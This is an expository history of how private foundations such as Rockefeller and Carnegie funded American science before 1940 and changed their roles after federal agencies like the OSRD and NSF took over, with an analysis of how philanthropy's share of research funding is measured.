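# How private foundations changed their role after governments began to fund science

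## Foundations as patrons of science before 1940

A private foundation is a tax-exempt body, usually funded by one donor or family, that gives grants or runs its own programs. In the early twentieth century, the largest foundations supporting science were the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation, which grew out of two American industrial fortunes. Together with a few smaller foundations, they supplied most of the outside money for research at American universities until the Second World War. Federal money then overtook theirs, and foundations had to ask what their smaller sums could still achieve. Officers of the Rockefeller Foundation had already faced a version of this question by 1933, when they decided to put most of their science budget into biology.

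### Endowments, grants and operating programs

The large foundations invest their capital, called an endowment, and use the returns to pay for their giving. The Rockefeller Foundation's investments earned about $7.6 million in 1940, according to its *Annual Report 1940* (1940). Its trustees appropriated about $9.85 million that year and took $1.15 million from the endowment to help cover the difference. Public health received the largest share ($2.75 million), followed by the natural sciences ($2.2 million).

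When a foundation appropriates money, it promises to pay it, but the payments may be spread over several years. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* (1933) lists payments of $14.8 million for a year in which the foundation took in $8.3 million. The foundation could pay out more than it took in because it had carried over about $50 million from earlier years, nearly all of which the trustees had already pledged.

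An endowment spares a foundation from raising money every year, but it makes the foundation's income depend on the markets. The historian Robert Kohler reports in *The Management of Science* that the Rockefeller Foundation's securities yielded 6.59 percent of book value in 1929 and 4.21 percent in 1933. The same holdings therefore produced over a third less income, and prices after the crash were too low for the trustees to make up the difference by selling capital.

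A foundation can give grants to universities or scientists, who then do the work, or run an operating program, in which its own staff do it. The two arrangements give the foundation different degrees of control and responsibility. The Rockefeller Foundation used both. Its International Health Division employed scientists who fought hookworm, malaria and yellow fever in many countries, while its divisions for the medical sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities mostly gave money to others. In the foundation's *Annual Report, 1958* (1958), Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division from 1932, looked back on his program. He accepted more responsibility for what the foundation's own staff had done in the field than for work done under grants, for which he thought the scientists deserved the credit.

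### Patrons and employers

Government and industry both spent more on research before the war than the foundations did. Kohler nevertheless calls the foundations the most significant patrons of academic science, because government and industry designed the research they paid for and had their own employees carry it out. This spending affected universities only indirectly, by creating jobs for the scientists they trained. The foundations funded people they did not employ, and by choosing whom and what to fund, they also influenced which ideas received attention.

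Kohler's distinction is between kinds of money rather than amounts, and it has exceptions, the biggest of which is agriculture. The Department of Agriculture had long paid for research on crops and livestock. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations*, an online history from a science-policy center, notes that health research had no federal program of comparable size before the war. In 1904, Congress gave $50,000 to the Hygienic Laboratory, the forerunner of the National Institutes of Health. Drug companies started to spend heavily on research in the 1930s, but mainly in their own laboratories, as one would expect from Kohler's distinction.

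Professors could not count on their universities either. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center's *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, universities spent far more on teaching than on research in 1913. Rockefeller money arrived in quantity in the 1920s, but mainly for buildings and endowment. The General Education Board, a sister organization of the foundation, put $12.2 million into the natural sciences in the United States and earmarked 1.1 percent of it for research. Nine institutions received 98 percent of the total, under a policy that officers described as making the peaks higher.

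Trustees were cautious partly for political reasons, since critics suspected the big foundations of being a vested interest in disguise. They feared that picking individual scientists would make them seem to dictate the course of science, and they doubted that they or their officers knew enough to judge a research proposal. From 1919, therefore, the foundation paid for science fellowships but let the National Research Council, a body of professors, industry professionals and government representatives, choose the fellows.

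### The 1933 decision

By the mid-1920s this way of giving had stopped working. American universities had grown, partly on Rockefeller money, and so had gifts from alumni and the cost of research. Kohler argues that the foundation, with its fixed endowment, could no longer sway the whole of academic science through capital grants and had to do fewer things to remain a significant influence. Its small size relative to academic science was therefore a problem well before the federal government was involved, as it would be after the war.

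In 1928 the trustees merged most of the overlapping Rockefeller boards into one foundation with a new natural sciences division. The division's director, Warren Weaver, was a mathematician from the University of Wisconsin with no training in biology. He thought its budget of roughly $2 million a year was substantial but very small compared with the opportunities in all of science. Early in 1933 the trustees considered the argument, made in a memorandum, that people had learned to control inanimate forces faster than living ones. They then adopted a program to apply the tools of physics and chemistry to living matter. Weaver first called this "vital processes" and later "experimental biology", and in 1938 he coined the name still used today, molecular biology.

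The decision reversed an existing preference for the physical sciences. Up to 1932 the Rockefeller boards had given nearly $44 million to the natural sciences, and where they had specified a field, the physical sciences had received almost four times as much as the biological ones. From 1933 officers also chose the subject first and then looked for outstanding people within it. Previously they had looked for outstanding people and institutions, with some attention to subject.

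Dean Rusk, the foundation's president in 1958, gave four reasons for the choice in his introduction to Weaver's retrospective:

1. The life sciences could add to the understanding of human beings, whose well-being was a basic concern of the foundation's charter.
2. They had close links with medicine and public health, the foundation's main interests in its first decades.
3. Several of them seemed ready, in the early 1930s, for a rapid advance.
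4. They were getting less public interest and less money than their intellectual promise and their practical uses warranted.

Rusk was writing a quarter of a century later, when the program already looked like a success, so his account may be too tidy. But there is evidence from the time that support was short. In a February 1934 report to the trustees, which Kohler quotes at length, Weaver said that many of the techniques for a new biology were at hand, but that "direction, stimulation, support and leadership are for the most part lacking".

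Weaver also wrote later, in the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report, that advances in physics could be expected to come without special or additional money. This was in effect a worry about crowding out, which happens when one funder's money displaces another's, though Weaver did not use the term. His 1936 decision on nutrition research is a clearer example, because the reasoning dates from the time. Government agencies and the pharmaceutical industry already supported the field well, so Weaver confined himself to the biochemistry of vitamins. Funding what larger funders leave out of a field they already support is now called gap-filling. So even before the federal government became a patron of academic biology, foundation officers were choosing subjects partly by what others neglected.

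Neglect alone was never enough to win a field the foundation's support. In 1938 Weaver described biophysics as "still for the most part an orphan subject", which able young physicists avoided because it offered them little chance of a permanent job. It needed field-building, which means paying for the people, posts, journals and institutions that turn a topic into an established research field. For biophysics that meant endowed chairs, laboratories and years of recruitment, which the foundation was unwilling to take on. Weaver preferred biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had departments and recruits but also had promising areas that nobody had developed. As Kohler reconstructs the rule, the ideal field had some success behind it and obvious potential. It should not be so needy that results would take a large investment to appear, nor so well supplied that more money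 would add little.

Chance and politics also played a part. Weaver's predecessor, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, favored the sciences behind forestry and agriculture, and might have steered the division toward them if he had not resigned in 1931. Weaver's own first plan, from the autumn of 1932, also covered earth science and psychology, until the foundation's president, Max Mason, narrowed it. The Depression had turned part of the public against physical science, which some blamed for the slump, and there was talk of a moratorium on research. Biology had a better reputation. Weaver's 1934 appeal to the trustees also raised hopes that are not on Rusk's list, including a genetics with which "to breed, in the future, superior men". Underfunding was a consideration in 1933, but it is hard to say how much it influenced the decision.

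### The case against planning

The program had opponents within the Rockefeller institutions. In December 1933 the trustees appointed a committee to appraise the foundation's work, and in 1934 its chairman, the trustee Raymond Fosdick, sought the views of outside scientists. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, a separate organization with its own endowment, was the most hostile. He argued that such a plan would shut out some areas of research and tempt scientists into others for the sake of a grant. He also thought it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate the funding of biology. Henry Dakin, a biochemist with a private laboratory, wanted less planning and more opportunism. One trustee wanted to move much of the money from long-term research to the study of crime because the country was in crisis.

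Fosdick accepted part of Flexner's point. He wrote that if a foundation announces an interest in astronomy, plenty of institutions will discover a zeal for it. He concluded that officers should choose with great care, and he kept the program. The disagreement was about values as much as facts. In 1936 Weaver measured his success by how far he had changed the course of biology, which was what Flexner feared money would do. The advice of David Edsall, dean of the Harvard Medical School and a trustee, did depend on facts. Edsall favored applying physics to biology but expected decades of slow accumulation, and saw no evidence that large sums would bring quick results. Fosdick took his advice, and the trustees held budgets down and told officers to select more strictly.

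### What the program paid for

Hard times had led the foundation to suspend large gifts to institutions, so Weaver came to rely on project grants, which averaged about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years. A typical grant let physical scientists and biologists work together to apply a new technique to a biological problem, while the university covered the overhead. By the end of 1934, Weaver had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics.

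Much of the money went into instruments. High-speed analytical ultracentrifuges spin a liquid fast enough to separate the large molecules in it. In 1936 there were only two in the world, in Uppsala and London, and a Rockefeller grant paid for a third at the University of Wisconsin. Between 1937 and 1939 the foundation helped laboratories in seven places, including Copenhagen, Paris and Berkeley, install cyclotrons or other devices that produced isotopes. Biologists could use the isotopes to label atoms and follow them through a living body. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the main beneficiaries also included Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes govern metabolism.

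Weaver's financial record in the Rockefeller Foundation's 1958 report covers the 27 years from 1932 through 1958. The whole program cost $88,348,093, including agriculture, which the foundation took up only in the 1940s. Experimental biology accounted for $48,947,152, or about $1.8 million a year on average. Of the $88 million, 62.5 percent paid for research by scientists at universities and other laboratories, 16.4 percent for field operations by the foundation's own staff, and 13.5 percent for fellowships. Buildings and endowment together received under 8 percent. Before 1932, the Rockefeller boards had put nearly 40 percent of their science money into broad support, often for buildings or endowment. About 1,400 people held fellowships or scholarships in the natural sciences and agriculture over the 27 years, most of them outside their own countries.

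Accounts differ on whether all this created molecular biology. The forum post *A report on scientific branch creation* gives a popular version, in which Weaver "basically created the field" with very early funding. Kohler makes the narrower claim that the program brought real changes of direction in certain disciplines, above all biochemistry, where a new generation that knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge emerged in the late 1930s. According to García Deister (2011), the historian Pnina Abir-Am objects that although the foundation was one of the most stable sources of money during the shift to molecular biology, it does not follow that it was important to the discipline's emergence. García Deister notes that Abir-Am does accept that the foundation sped up the turn to molecular methods.

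Weaver would probably have agreed with the skeptics about method. He wrote in 1958 that a research grant is "an experiment without a control", since nobody can know what would have happened without it. In 1936 he had privately estimated that a considerable part of the support had added to the quantity of research without changing its nature or quality, though he believed that certain lines of work would not have existed otherwise. Identifiable machines and careers support the narrower claim that the program brought physical tools into biology and trained people to use them, but showing that it founded a discipline would require a comparison that nobody has.

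In 1940 the trustees made an exception to the biology program and gave a large grant toward a giant cyclotron that the physicist Ernest Lawrence was building at Berkeley. Weaver recalled that it had seemed then as if the machine might always be the largest of its kind. Bigger and better ones were soon built, and federal funding for science was about to overshadow the foundations' grants.

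## The federal takeover of science funding, 1940 to 1960, and what it left to foundations

In June 1940, while the United States was still neutral, the federal government set up the National Defense Research Committee to bring civilian scientists into military research. Its head was Vannevar Bush, an engineer and president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a research institute endowed by Andrew Carnegie. A year later the committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had its own budget and also covered medicine. Within ten years, federal money had become the normal source of funding for academic science.

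### Wartime contracts

Bush's office signed research contracts with the universities and companies where scientists worked. The contracts covered the cost of the research but no profit. Like the foundations, the government was now paying for the work of people it did not employ.

According to Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent nearly half a billion dollars on 2,300 contracts with 321 companies and 142 academic and nonprofit organizations. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the California Institute of Technology, Harvard and Columbia received the most. American universities had spent about $28 million on research in 1938. In 1943–44 the OSRD alone contracted for $90 million of research at universities and colleges. At that rate, less than two years of contracts would have used up the Rockefeller Foundation's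 entire principal fund, which was $138 million at the end of 1946.

Medicine had been the foundations' strongest field, and the government quickly funded research there too. By December 1944 the OSRD's medical committee had signed 496 contracts with 120 institutions, nearly all universities or teaching hospitals. The work included penicillin, blood substitutes and the treatment of malaria. It had cost a little over $15 million by mid-1944, and Bush's medical advisers said that private funds had not been available for it.

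### Kilgore's bills and Bush's report

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, began to plan for permanent federal support in the middle of the war. He introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945, and the first two died in committee. Kilgore wanted one agency to fund basic and applied research, include the social sciences, spread its money across the country and answer to elected officials. Bush also wanted federal support to continue, but he sent Kilgore a 12-page letter of objections to his design. According to *The National Science Foundation*, by the agency's historian George Mazuzan, Bush then maneuvered to have President Roosevelt ask him for a report on the subject. Roosevelt did so in November 1944, and Bush delivered the report to President Truman in July 1945.

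*Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush 1945) proposed a National Research Foundation, a federal agency despite its name. The agency would give grants and contracts to universities and other outside institutions, and would run no laboratories of its own. The institutions would control the research, and the agency's funds would be stable enough to support programs of five years or longer. The president would appoint nine part-time members, who would choose the agency's director.

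Part of Bush's case for federal funding was that private money was no longer enough. Medical research had depended on endowment income, foundation grants and private donations, and he wrote that all of these were "diminishing" while costs rose. His medical advisers reported that income from medical schools' existing endowments had fallen by a third in ten years, that new endowment had become scarce, and that high taxes made large gifts unlikely in future. Foundations were also earning less on their endowments. A school that lost income usually cut research first, because it still had to pay for teaching and overhead.

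A second committee, chaired by Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, examined the roles of public and private money in the natural sciences. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation was a member. The committee concluded that gifts, endowments, foundation grants and state appropriations together could not meet the need.

The figures in Bush's report support a more limited claim. Endowed research institutes spent $5.2 million in 1930 and $4.5 million in 1940, but research spending at colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million over the same decade. The academic share of research spending fell because industry and government, which together spent six times as much as universities and institutes in 1930, spent nearly ten times as much in 1940, almost all of it on applied work. Bush's stronger argument was that this applied work drew on basic knowledge, much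 of which had come from European laboratories that the war had ruined.

Inflation made matters worse, though Bowman's committee exaggerated its effect. Prices had risen by 27 percent since 1940, which the committee compared to a cut of a quarter to a third in every research budget. The loss of purchasing power was actually about a fifth. Like the universities, the Rockefeller Foundation lost purchasing power. Its investment income grew by only about 12 percent between 1940 and 1946, to $8.5 million.

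### Five years of dispute

Bush had arranged for Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington to introduce a bill based on the report as soon as it came out. Kilgore, who reportedly felt double-crossed, submitted a rival bill a few days later. Both sides favored federal support for science, but they disagreed about who should own patents on government-funded research, whether to spread money geographically, whether to include the social sciences, how to balance basic and applied work, and above all who should be in charge.

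Bush feared political control of research, so he wanted a part-time board dominated by scientists to appoint the director. Congress passed a bill along these lines in 1947, but Truman vetoed it, objecting that the agency would be "divorced from control by the people". His administration wanted the president to appoint the director and the board mainly to advise.

Roosevelt's budget director, Harold Smith, had already used the same argument in 1945 against a smaller plan. The Army and Navy had asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body, to run a Research Board for National Security after the war. According to *The Postwar Organization of Science* (National Academies Press), Smith warned that the board would not answer to any part of the government, and Roosevelt then barred the services from transferring money to it. The Rockefeller Foundation had let the Academy's research council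 choose its fellows, but the government wanted control over how public money was spent.

While Congress argued, other agencies took over most of what Bush had planned for one:

- The Navy won approval in 1946 for an Office of Naval Research. A naval officer headed it, but a civilian chief scientist ran the research program. It paid for much unclassified basic research with little bearing on the Navy, let scientists publish their results, and asked eminent scientists to judge proposals.
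- The Atomic Energy Commission took control of the atomic bomb project's facilities in January 1947. It supported basic research and fellowships, mainly in physics.
- The National Institutes of Health, part of the Public Health Service, added grants to outside scientists to the work of their own laboratories. Congress gave them growing sums, partly in response to a lobbying campaign that the philanthropist Mary Lasker led.

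Truman signed the National Science Foundation Act on May 10, 1950. The president would appoint the director and a National Science Board of 24 part-time members, and the director and board would share decisions. Congress settled the other disputes with vague wording. For instance, the agency was to avoid "undue concentration" of its funds, but its leaders were left to decide what counted as undue.

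The National Science Foundation had little money at first. Bush had proposed $33.5 million for the first year and $122.5 million for the fifth. Congress appropriated $225,000 for fiscal year 1951, enough to open an office, and $3.5 million for 1952, when the agency had asked for nearly its legal limit of $15 million. In 1949–50, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90 percent of a federal research and development budget of about $1 billion. The National Science Foundation's budget reached $132.9 million only in fiscal year 1959, after the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellites had alarmed Congress. Private foundations had therefore lost their position to the military, atomic and medical agencies several years before the new agency had much to spend.

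### Would federal grants drive out private gifts?

Bush and his committees expected some crowding out. Bush thought his plan would limit the effect on gifts from local governments, foundations and private donors, but he thought some effect was unavoidable. He wrote that the country needed research so much that "the risk must be accepted". Bowman's committee, which included Weaver, a senior foundation officer, feared that individuals would lose interest in giving, that states would cut their support, and that "the great foundations might turn their attention to other fields".

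The committees also looked for ways to keep federal money from driving out private support. The medical advisers wanted federal aid to start modestly. They thought that giving institutions more money than they could use well would encourage mediocre work and drive away university and foundation support. Bowman's committee suggested giving some grants on a matching basis. It was reassured by the example of the agricultural colleges, which had received federal aid for over 80 years. It found no sign that this aid had discouraged other donors.

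Ten years after the act, the chairman of the National Science Board reviewed the old worries in a foreword to the agency's annual report. He reported that universities were receiving more than ever from individuals, private foundations and industry, and he thought it reasonable to assume that the agency's grants had helped. Economists call this effect crowding in, the opposite of crowding out. But the chairman was defending his own agency, and the rise in gifts does not prove that its grants contributed. The 1950s were prosperous, and private giving might have grown as fast, or faster, without federal grants.

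He also addressed the worry that the government might suddenly withdraw its support. He called withdrawal unthinkable because it would gravely threaten the life of the universities. This was less reassuring than he intended, since it meant that after ten years the universities could no longer do without the money.

### How foundation officers saw their new position

Foundation people had helped design the federal system. Besides Weaver, Bush consulted Henry Allen Moe, who ran the John Simon Guggenheim Memorial Foundation and chaired the committee on scientific talent. Moe was also a Rockefeller trustee by 1946, as were Karl Compton, who had been a senior figure in wartime research, and Thomas Parran, the head of the Public Health Service. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Annual Report* for 1955–56 lists Bush as a trustee, alongside Caryl Haskins, another member of Bowman's committee.

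In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1946* (1946), Raymond Fosdick, by then the foundation's president, described its attempts to restart research in Europe and called private funds "utterly inadequate" for the task. He put his hopes in UNESCO, the new United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and in "ample funds which only governments are in a position to provide". He still saw a role for the foundation in making modest grants to a few universities, libraries and research centers, and in helping scientists in different countries get back in touch.

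The Carnegie Corporation's retreat from higher education was much sharper. Time magazine, reporting on one of the corporation's annual reports, joked that "Uncle Andrew has been replaced by Uncle Sam". Carnegie's gifts to American colleges and universities had once averaged $6 million a year, or 6.6 percent of the institutions' total income, but had shrunk to $58,000, or about 0.009 percent. On these figures, the colleges' income had grown so much that $6 million would have been only about 0.9 percent of it. The rest of the drop came from the corporation's choice to spend on the Red Cross, the National War Fund and international relations, so federal science grants had not simply displaced Carnegie money.

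In the National Academies' *Science and Philanthropy* (2020), Robert Conn, president of the Kavli Foundation, which funds science, said that philanthropies reduced their support for science after the war because they thought the government was better suited to pay for it. Any such change at the Rockefeller Foundation was gradual. It appropriated $2.5 million for the natural sciences in 1946, slightly less than in 1940 after adjusting for inflation. But by 1946 the social sciences, at $2.6 million, had overtaken public health as its largest field.

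### What the settlement left uncovered

The largest gap in federal support within the universities was in the social sciences. Bush read Roosevelt's request as covering only the natural sciences and medicine, and Bowman's committee called support for the social sciences a separate issue. Kilgore wanted them included. The 1950 act named the mathematical, physical, medical, biological and engineering sciences, but covered the social sciences only under "other sciences", which Mazuzan describes as second-rate status. The National Science Foundation created a social science division only in 1957, and Congress added the social sciences to the agency's mandate in 1968. The federal plan left out the humanities altogether, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave them $1.3 million in 1946. Bowman's committee had hoped that federal science grants would free universities' own money for the social sciences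 and humanities. Moe's committee warned that generous science scholarships could draw too much of the country's talent away from everything else.

The federal settlement had a national purpose, so it left out work abroad. Bush wanted Americans to produce fundamental knowledge at home because Europe could no longer supply it. He proposed federal money for international congresses, the exchange of information and possibly fellowships, but none for rebuilding foreign laboratories. The Rockefeller Foundation raised the share of its appropriations that went abroad from 36 percent in 1945 to 44 percent in 1946, excluding a large grant to the General Education Board. It gave $250,000 to equip 35 French laboratories, and after Japan's surrender it awarded 240 fellowships and travel grants to Europeans. It also put $250,000 into an agricultural program in Mexico. In 1947 it appropriated $23.4 million,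 the most in its history. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1947* (1947), $10 million of this went in a single grant to the China Medical Board, which supported medical education in China.

Researchers without a record were at a disadvantage for a different reason. The National Science Foundation always had more good proposals than it could fund, and outside scientists judged each applicant's biographical information along with the planned work. James Conant, the first chairman of its board, believed there was "no substitute for first-class men", and most early awards went to a few universities. A later chairman conceded that the reviewers could be too conservative and unimaginative. The agency paid for graduate fellowships from 1952, so the difficulty was greatest for young scientists who had finished their training but had not yet built a record. The Alfred P. Sloan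 Foundation, which a head of General Motors had set up, began research fellowships for them in 1955.

Bush's advisers asked for flexible money and did not get it. The medical committee wanted unrestricted grants that local boards at each school would manage. It argued that a promising lead might prove false within a month or two, and that a central agency could not move people and equipment to better work that quickly. The National Science Foundation instead copied most private foundations, including Rockefeller, and chose project grants, with up to 15 percent added for indirect costs. It considered these the best way to find the strongest research and cover all fields. The medical committee had complained that foundations preferred short-term grants that promised immediate results. Foundations were free to give with fewer restrictions, but they did not always do so. The most striking example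 of less restricted giving came in December 1955, when the Ford Foundation announced half a billion dollars for private colleges, medical schools and hospitals, much of it for endowment and general needs.

Politically sensitive subjects were risky for any agency that depended on Congress for annual funding. Foundations had no appropriations to lose, and the Rockefeller Foundation had paid, through the National Research Council, for Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behavior. But Congress could still threaten foundations' tax exemption and reputation. In 1954 a House committee held hearings on whether foundations were promoting subversive ideas. *Foundations*, a hostile account by the committee's general counsel, René Wormser, lists Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie among the committee's subjects, along with the Social Science Research Council, which distributed foundation money to scholars.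 The Rockefeller Foundation ended its support for Kinsey's work the same year.

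## Philanthropy's share of research money since 1940

Philanthropy paid for a much smaller part of American research in the mid-1950s than in 1940. Published figures for its share in recent years range from 8 to 42 percent, although most use the same federal data. The figures cover different kinds of research and are percentages of different totals, and only some of them count income from old gifts.

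### From 1940 to the 1960s

The National Science Foundation's record of who pays for research starts in 1953, so it misses the years in which federal money overtook private money. The best estimate for 1940 covers only medical research. The country spent about $45 million on it that year, of which industry paid $25 million, philanthropy $17 million and the federal government $3 million. Philanthropy here includes income from endowments as well as foundation grants. On these sums it supplied 38 percent of the total, and 85 percent of what did not come from industry. (The published estimate also gives philanthropy's share as 26 percent, which does not fit its own dollar amounts.)

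According to Ladimer's *Trends in Support and Expenditures For Medical Research, 1941-52*, medical research cost $173 million in 1952, and the federal government paid 42 percent of it. Spending by all other funders, including industry, rose from about $42 million to $100 million over the period. Because prices nearly doubled, this was only a small increase in real terms, and their share of the total fell from 93 to 58 percent.

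Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector* (2006) contains the federal data series on basic research, meaning work with no particular application in view. In 1953 nonprofit funders provided $28 million of the national total of $460 million, or 6 percent. But that total includes spending by company and government laboratories, which foundations seldom supported. Universities and nonprofit research institutes spent about $172 million, of which the federal government paid 63 percent and nonprofit funders 16 percent. Universities added $6 million of their own.

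Philanthropy supplied over four fifths of the nonindustrial money in medicine in 1940, and about a sixth of the money for basic research at universities and institutes in 1953. The two figures cover different fields and use different definitions, but the drop is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

The decline continued for at least another decade. The Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025), which advises donors, reports that philanthropy and universities' own funds together paid for about 20 percent of basic research at universities and nonprofit institutes in 1953 and 14 percent in 1965. By 2023 their combined share had risen to 39 percent, while the federal share had fallen from 76 percent in 1965 to 51 percent.

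Most of this apparently strong recovery in philanthropy came from growth in the universities' own funds. In *Philanthropy and Basic Research*, the Alliance's president, France Córdova, used 2021 data to put nonprofit funds at 16 percent of basic research and universities' funds at 22 percent. The share from direct giving was therefore about the same as in 1953, while the universities' share had grown from under 4 percent. How much philanthropy has recovered depends on how much of the universities' money originally came from donors.

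### How researchers measure the share

Most estimates start from a federal survey in which universities report what they spent on research and who paid for it. The survey's category for nonprofit funders includes both private foundations and public charities such as the American Cancer Society, which raise money from the general public. Figures for philanthropy therefore overstate what foundations give. Before 2010, the survey had no separate category for nonprofit funders, and universities reported grants from these funders under "other".

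Universities report research spending from their own accounts separately, as institutional funds. This category includes research paid for from endowments, tuition, patent royalties, hospital revenue or state support, as well as overhead that outside grants don't cover. Foundations pay less overhead than the federal government, so some institutional spending covers the unpaid overhead on foundation grants. Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016) interviewed university offices for *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* and found that the offices differed in what they counted as institutional funds.

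Legacy philanthropy is research money from endowments created by past gifts. Estimates of philanthropy's share that exclude it leave out, for example, any research that universities still fund from endowments the Rockefeller boards gave them in the 1920s. But counting all institutional funds as philanthropy would wrongly include tuition and patients' fees.

Foundations' tax returns offer another way to measure giving. They identify the foundation and the recipient and describe the purpose of each grant, but they omit gifts that individuals make directly to universities. Joshua Graff Zivin, in *Philanthropy plays a vital role in de-risking science investment*, searched these descriptions for keywords related to technologies that Congress had designated as critical. He found only about $130 million in grants between 2010 and 2020, but thought this was probably an undercount because the descriptions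 are less than a sentence long and many foundations had not filed electronically in the earlier years.

Murray (2013), in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities*, combined tax returns with records of large individual gifts, a survey of donations to universities and federal data. She estimated that the 50 universities with the largest research budgets received about $4 billion a year for research, research buildings and research endowments, half from foundations and half from individuals. This figure measures gifts received in a year, which can differ from the amount of research that gifts pay for that year, because a gift to an endowment may fund very little research in its first year but continue funding it for a century.

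Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023), in *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, tried to separate legacy philanthropy from the rest of the institutional funds. They studied the finances of several research universities, partly from confidential data, and concluded that endowments supplied roughly a quarter of these funds, or $4.8 billion of $20.6 billion in 2021. They added $7.0 billion that nonprofit funders gave to universities and $9.7 billion of nonprofit money at research institutes, for a total of $21.5 billion.

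They acknowledged that this involved "educated financial guesswork", since often no single person at a university knew the mix of sources behind its research money. The survey they cited in support does not confirm their estimate, because it measured something different. It found that universities with large endowments spent 22 percent of the endowment payout on academic programs and research, whereas their estimate of a quarter is a share of the universities' research money. The size of the estimate is still plausible. University endowments exceeded $800 billion and typically paid out 4 to 5 percent a year, or at least $32 billion, so $4.8 billion for research would be at most 15 percent of the payout.

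### One year, four percentages

Conn and three co-authors published figures for fiscal 2022 in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* (2025). They covered basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit institutes, where applied research means work toward a specific practical aim. In billions of dollars, the sources were:

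- Federal government: 53.6
- Current philanthropy, meaning that year's money from nonprofit funders: 16.7
- Legacy philanthropy: 5.7
- Universities' other own funds: 17.0
- Business and state and local government: 11.3

The total is $104.3 billion. The universities had reported $22.7 billion of institutional funds, and the authors assigned 25 percent of it to legacy philanthropy. The same data can produce very different percentages:

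| Counted as philanthropy | Compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current giving | All funding | 16.7 ÷ 104.3 | 16.0% |
| Current giving and legacy money | All funding | 22.4 ÷ 104.3 | 21.5% |
| Current giving and all institutional funds | All funding | 39.4 ÷ 104.3 | 37.8% |
| Current giving and legacy money | Federal funding | 22.4 ÷ 53.6 | 41.8% |

The last figure is the ratio of philanthropic to federal funding, so it would reach 100 percent if the two were equal. Conn and his colleagues use it prominently, and readers can easily mistake it for philanthropy's share of the total. Conn has an interest in the subject as a former president of the Kavli Foundation, but he and his colleagues show how they reached the number.

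The first and third rows differ only in how they treat institutional funds. Each additional tenth of those funds counted as philanthropy raises the share by about 2.2 percentage points. For the independent institutes, however, the authors counted all nonprofit money as philanthropy and deducted nothing for income from other sources.

### Murray's 30 percent and the later 15 percent

Murray's best-known finding is that philanthropy provided almost 30 percent of research funds at leading universities. In her data for 2009, the 50 universities that spent the most on research received $15 billion from the federal government, $1.7 billion from industry and $1.5 billion from the states. They also reported $4.3 billion of institutional funds and $2.4 billion from "other" sources, chiefly foundations and health charities. Murray counted both institutional and "other" funds as philanthropy, which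 gives $6.7 billion out of $24.9 billion, or 27 percent.

This figure is probably too high, although she called it a lower bound. If endowments supplied only a quarter of institutional funds, as Conn and colleagues estimated, philanthropy's share would fall to about 14 percent. Eight of the ten biggest spenders in her data were public universities, which can also draw on state support. Lanahan and colleagues found that institutional funds paid for 22 percent of research at public universities and 12 percent at private ones. One would expect the reverse if the money came mainly from endowments, because the leading private universities together have about twice the endowment of the leading public ones.

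The figure of roughly 15 percent for 2023 comes from the Science Philanthropy Alliance and covers direct giving to universities and nonprofit institutes. Including legacy money raises the share to about 21 percent of nearly $115 billion, according to *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (Feder, 2026). Most of the difference between Murray's figure and the 15 percent figure comes from how institutional funds were counted, so the two do not show that philanthropy's share halved between 2009 and 2023.

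The newest figures are in the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). In 2024, philanthropy, including legacy money, provided $27.0 billion, again 21 percent of the total, and the federal government provided $63.3 billion, or half. The data end before the federal cuts of 2025 and 2026.

Kate Lowry (2025), in *Science Philanthropy*, puts current philanthropy at $16.8 billion for 2023, almost exactly the 2021 amount, so direct giving fell after inflation. The philanthropic total rose from $21.5 billion to $24.2 billion over those two years, but nearly all of the increase came from the estimate for legacy money. That estimate rose partly because the Alliance assigned about 28 percent of institutional funds to endowments, while Conn and colleagues had assigned about 23 percent for 2021.

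### Philanthropy in all research and development

Philanthropy matters most at universities and nonprofit institutes, which do only part of the country's research. Businesses spent $127 billion on basic and applied research in 2021, mostly on their own projects, while the federal government spent $92 billion. Conn and colleagues included all funders and laboratories and found that philanthropy funded 8.2 percent of basic and applied research.

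Research in this sense made up about a third of American research and development. The rest was development, the work of turning research into products, which companies mostly pay for and do themselves. Philanthropy's $21.5 billion was therefore about 2.7 percent of all research and development in 2021, though the true share was slightly higher because donors also paid for some development.

A narrower count includes only nonprofit grants to universities. Peter Van Doren of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, puts these at $6.7 billion in 2023, compared with about $60 billion of federal money. By his estimate, foundations would need another $1.2 trillion of capital to replace the federal money at the usual payout of 5 percent a year. All the country's grant-making foundations together held about $960 billion, so they could not replace it even if they stopped giving to everything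 else.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Nonprofit funders spent more on U.S. basic research in 1955 than in 1953, but their share of the national total fell slightly. The federal series in Science and Engineering Indicators' *U.S. inflation-adjusted basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector* (2006) puts their spending, in 2000 dollars, at $153 million in 1953 and $184 million in 1955, an increase of 20 percent. Their share fell from 6.1 percent in 1953 to 6.0 percent in 1955 and 5.7 percent in 1956 because other funders' spending grew faster.

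The $16.7 billion of current philanthropy in 2022 was worth roughly $10 billion in 2000 dollars. It covered both applied and basic research, but even if only half went to basic research, nonprofit funders were spending over 30 times as much on it as in 1953. Their share of research money at universities and institutes was about the same as before.

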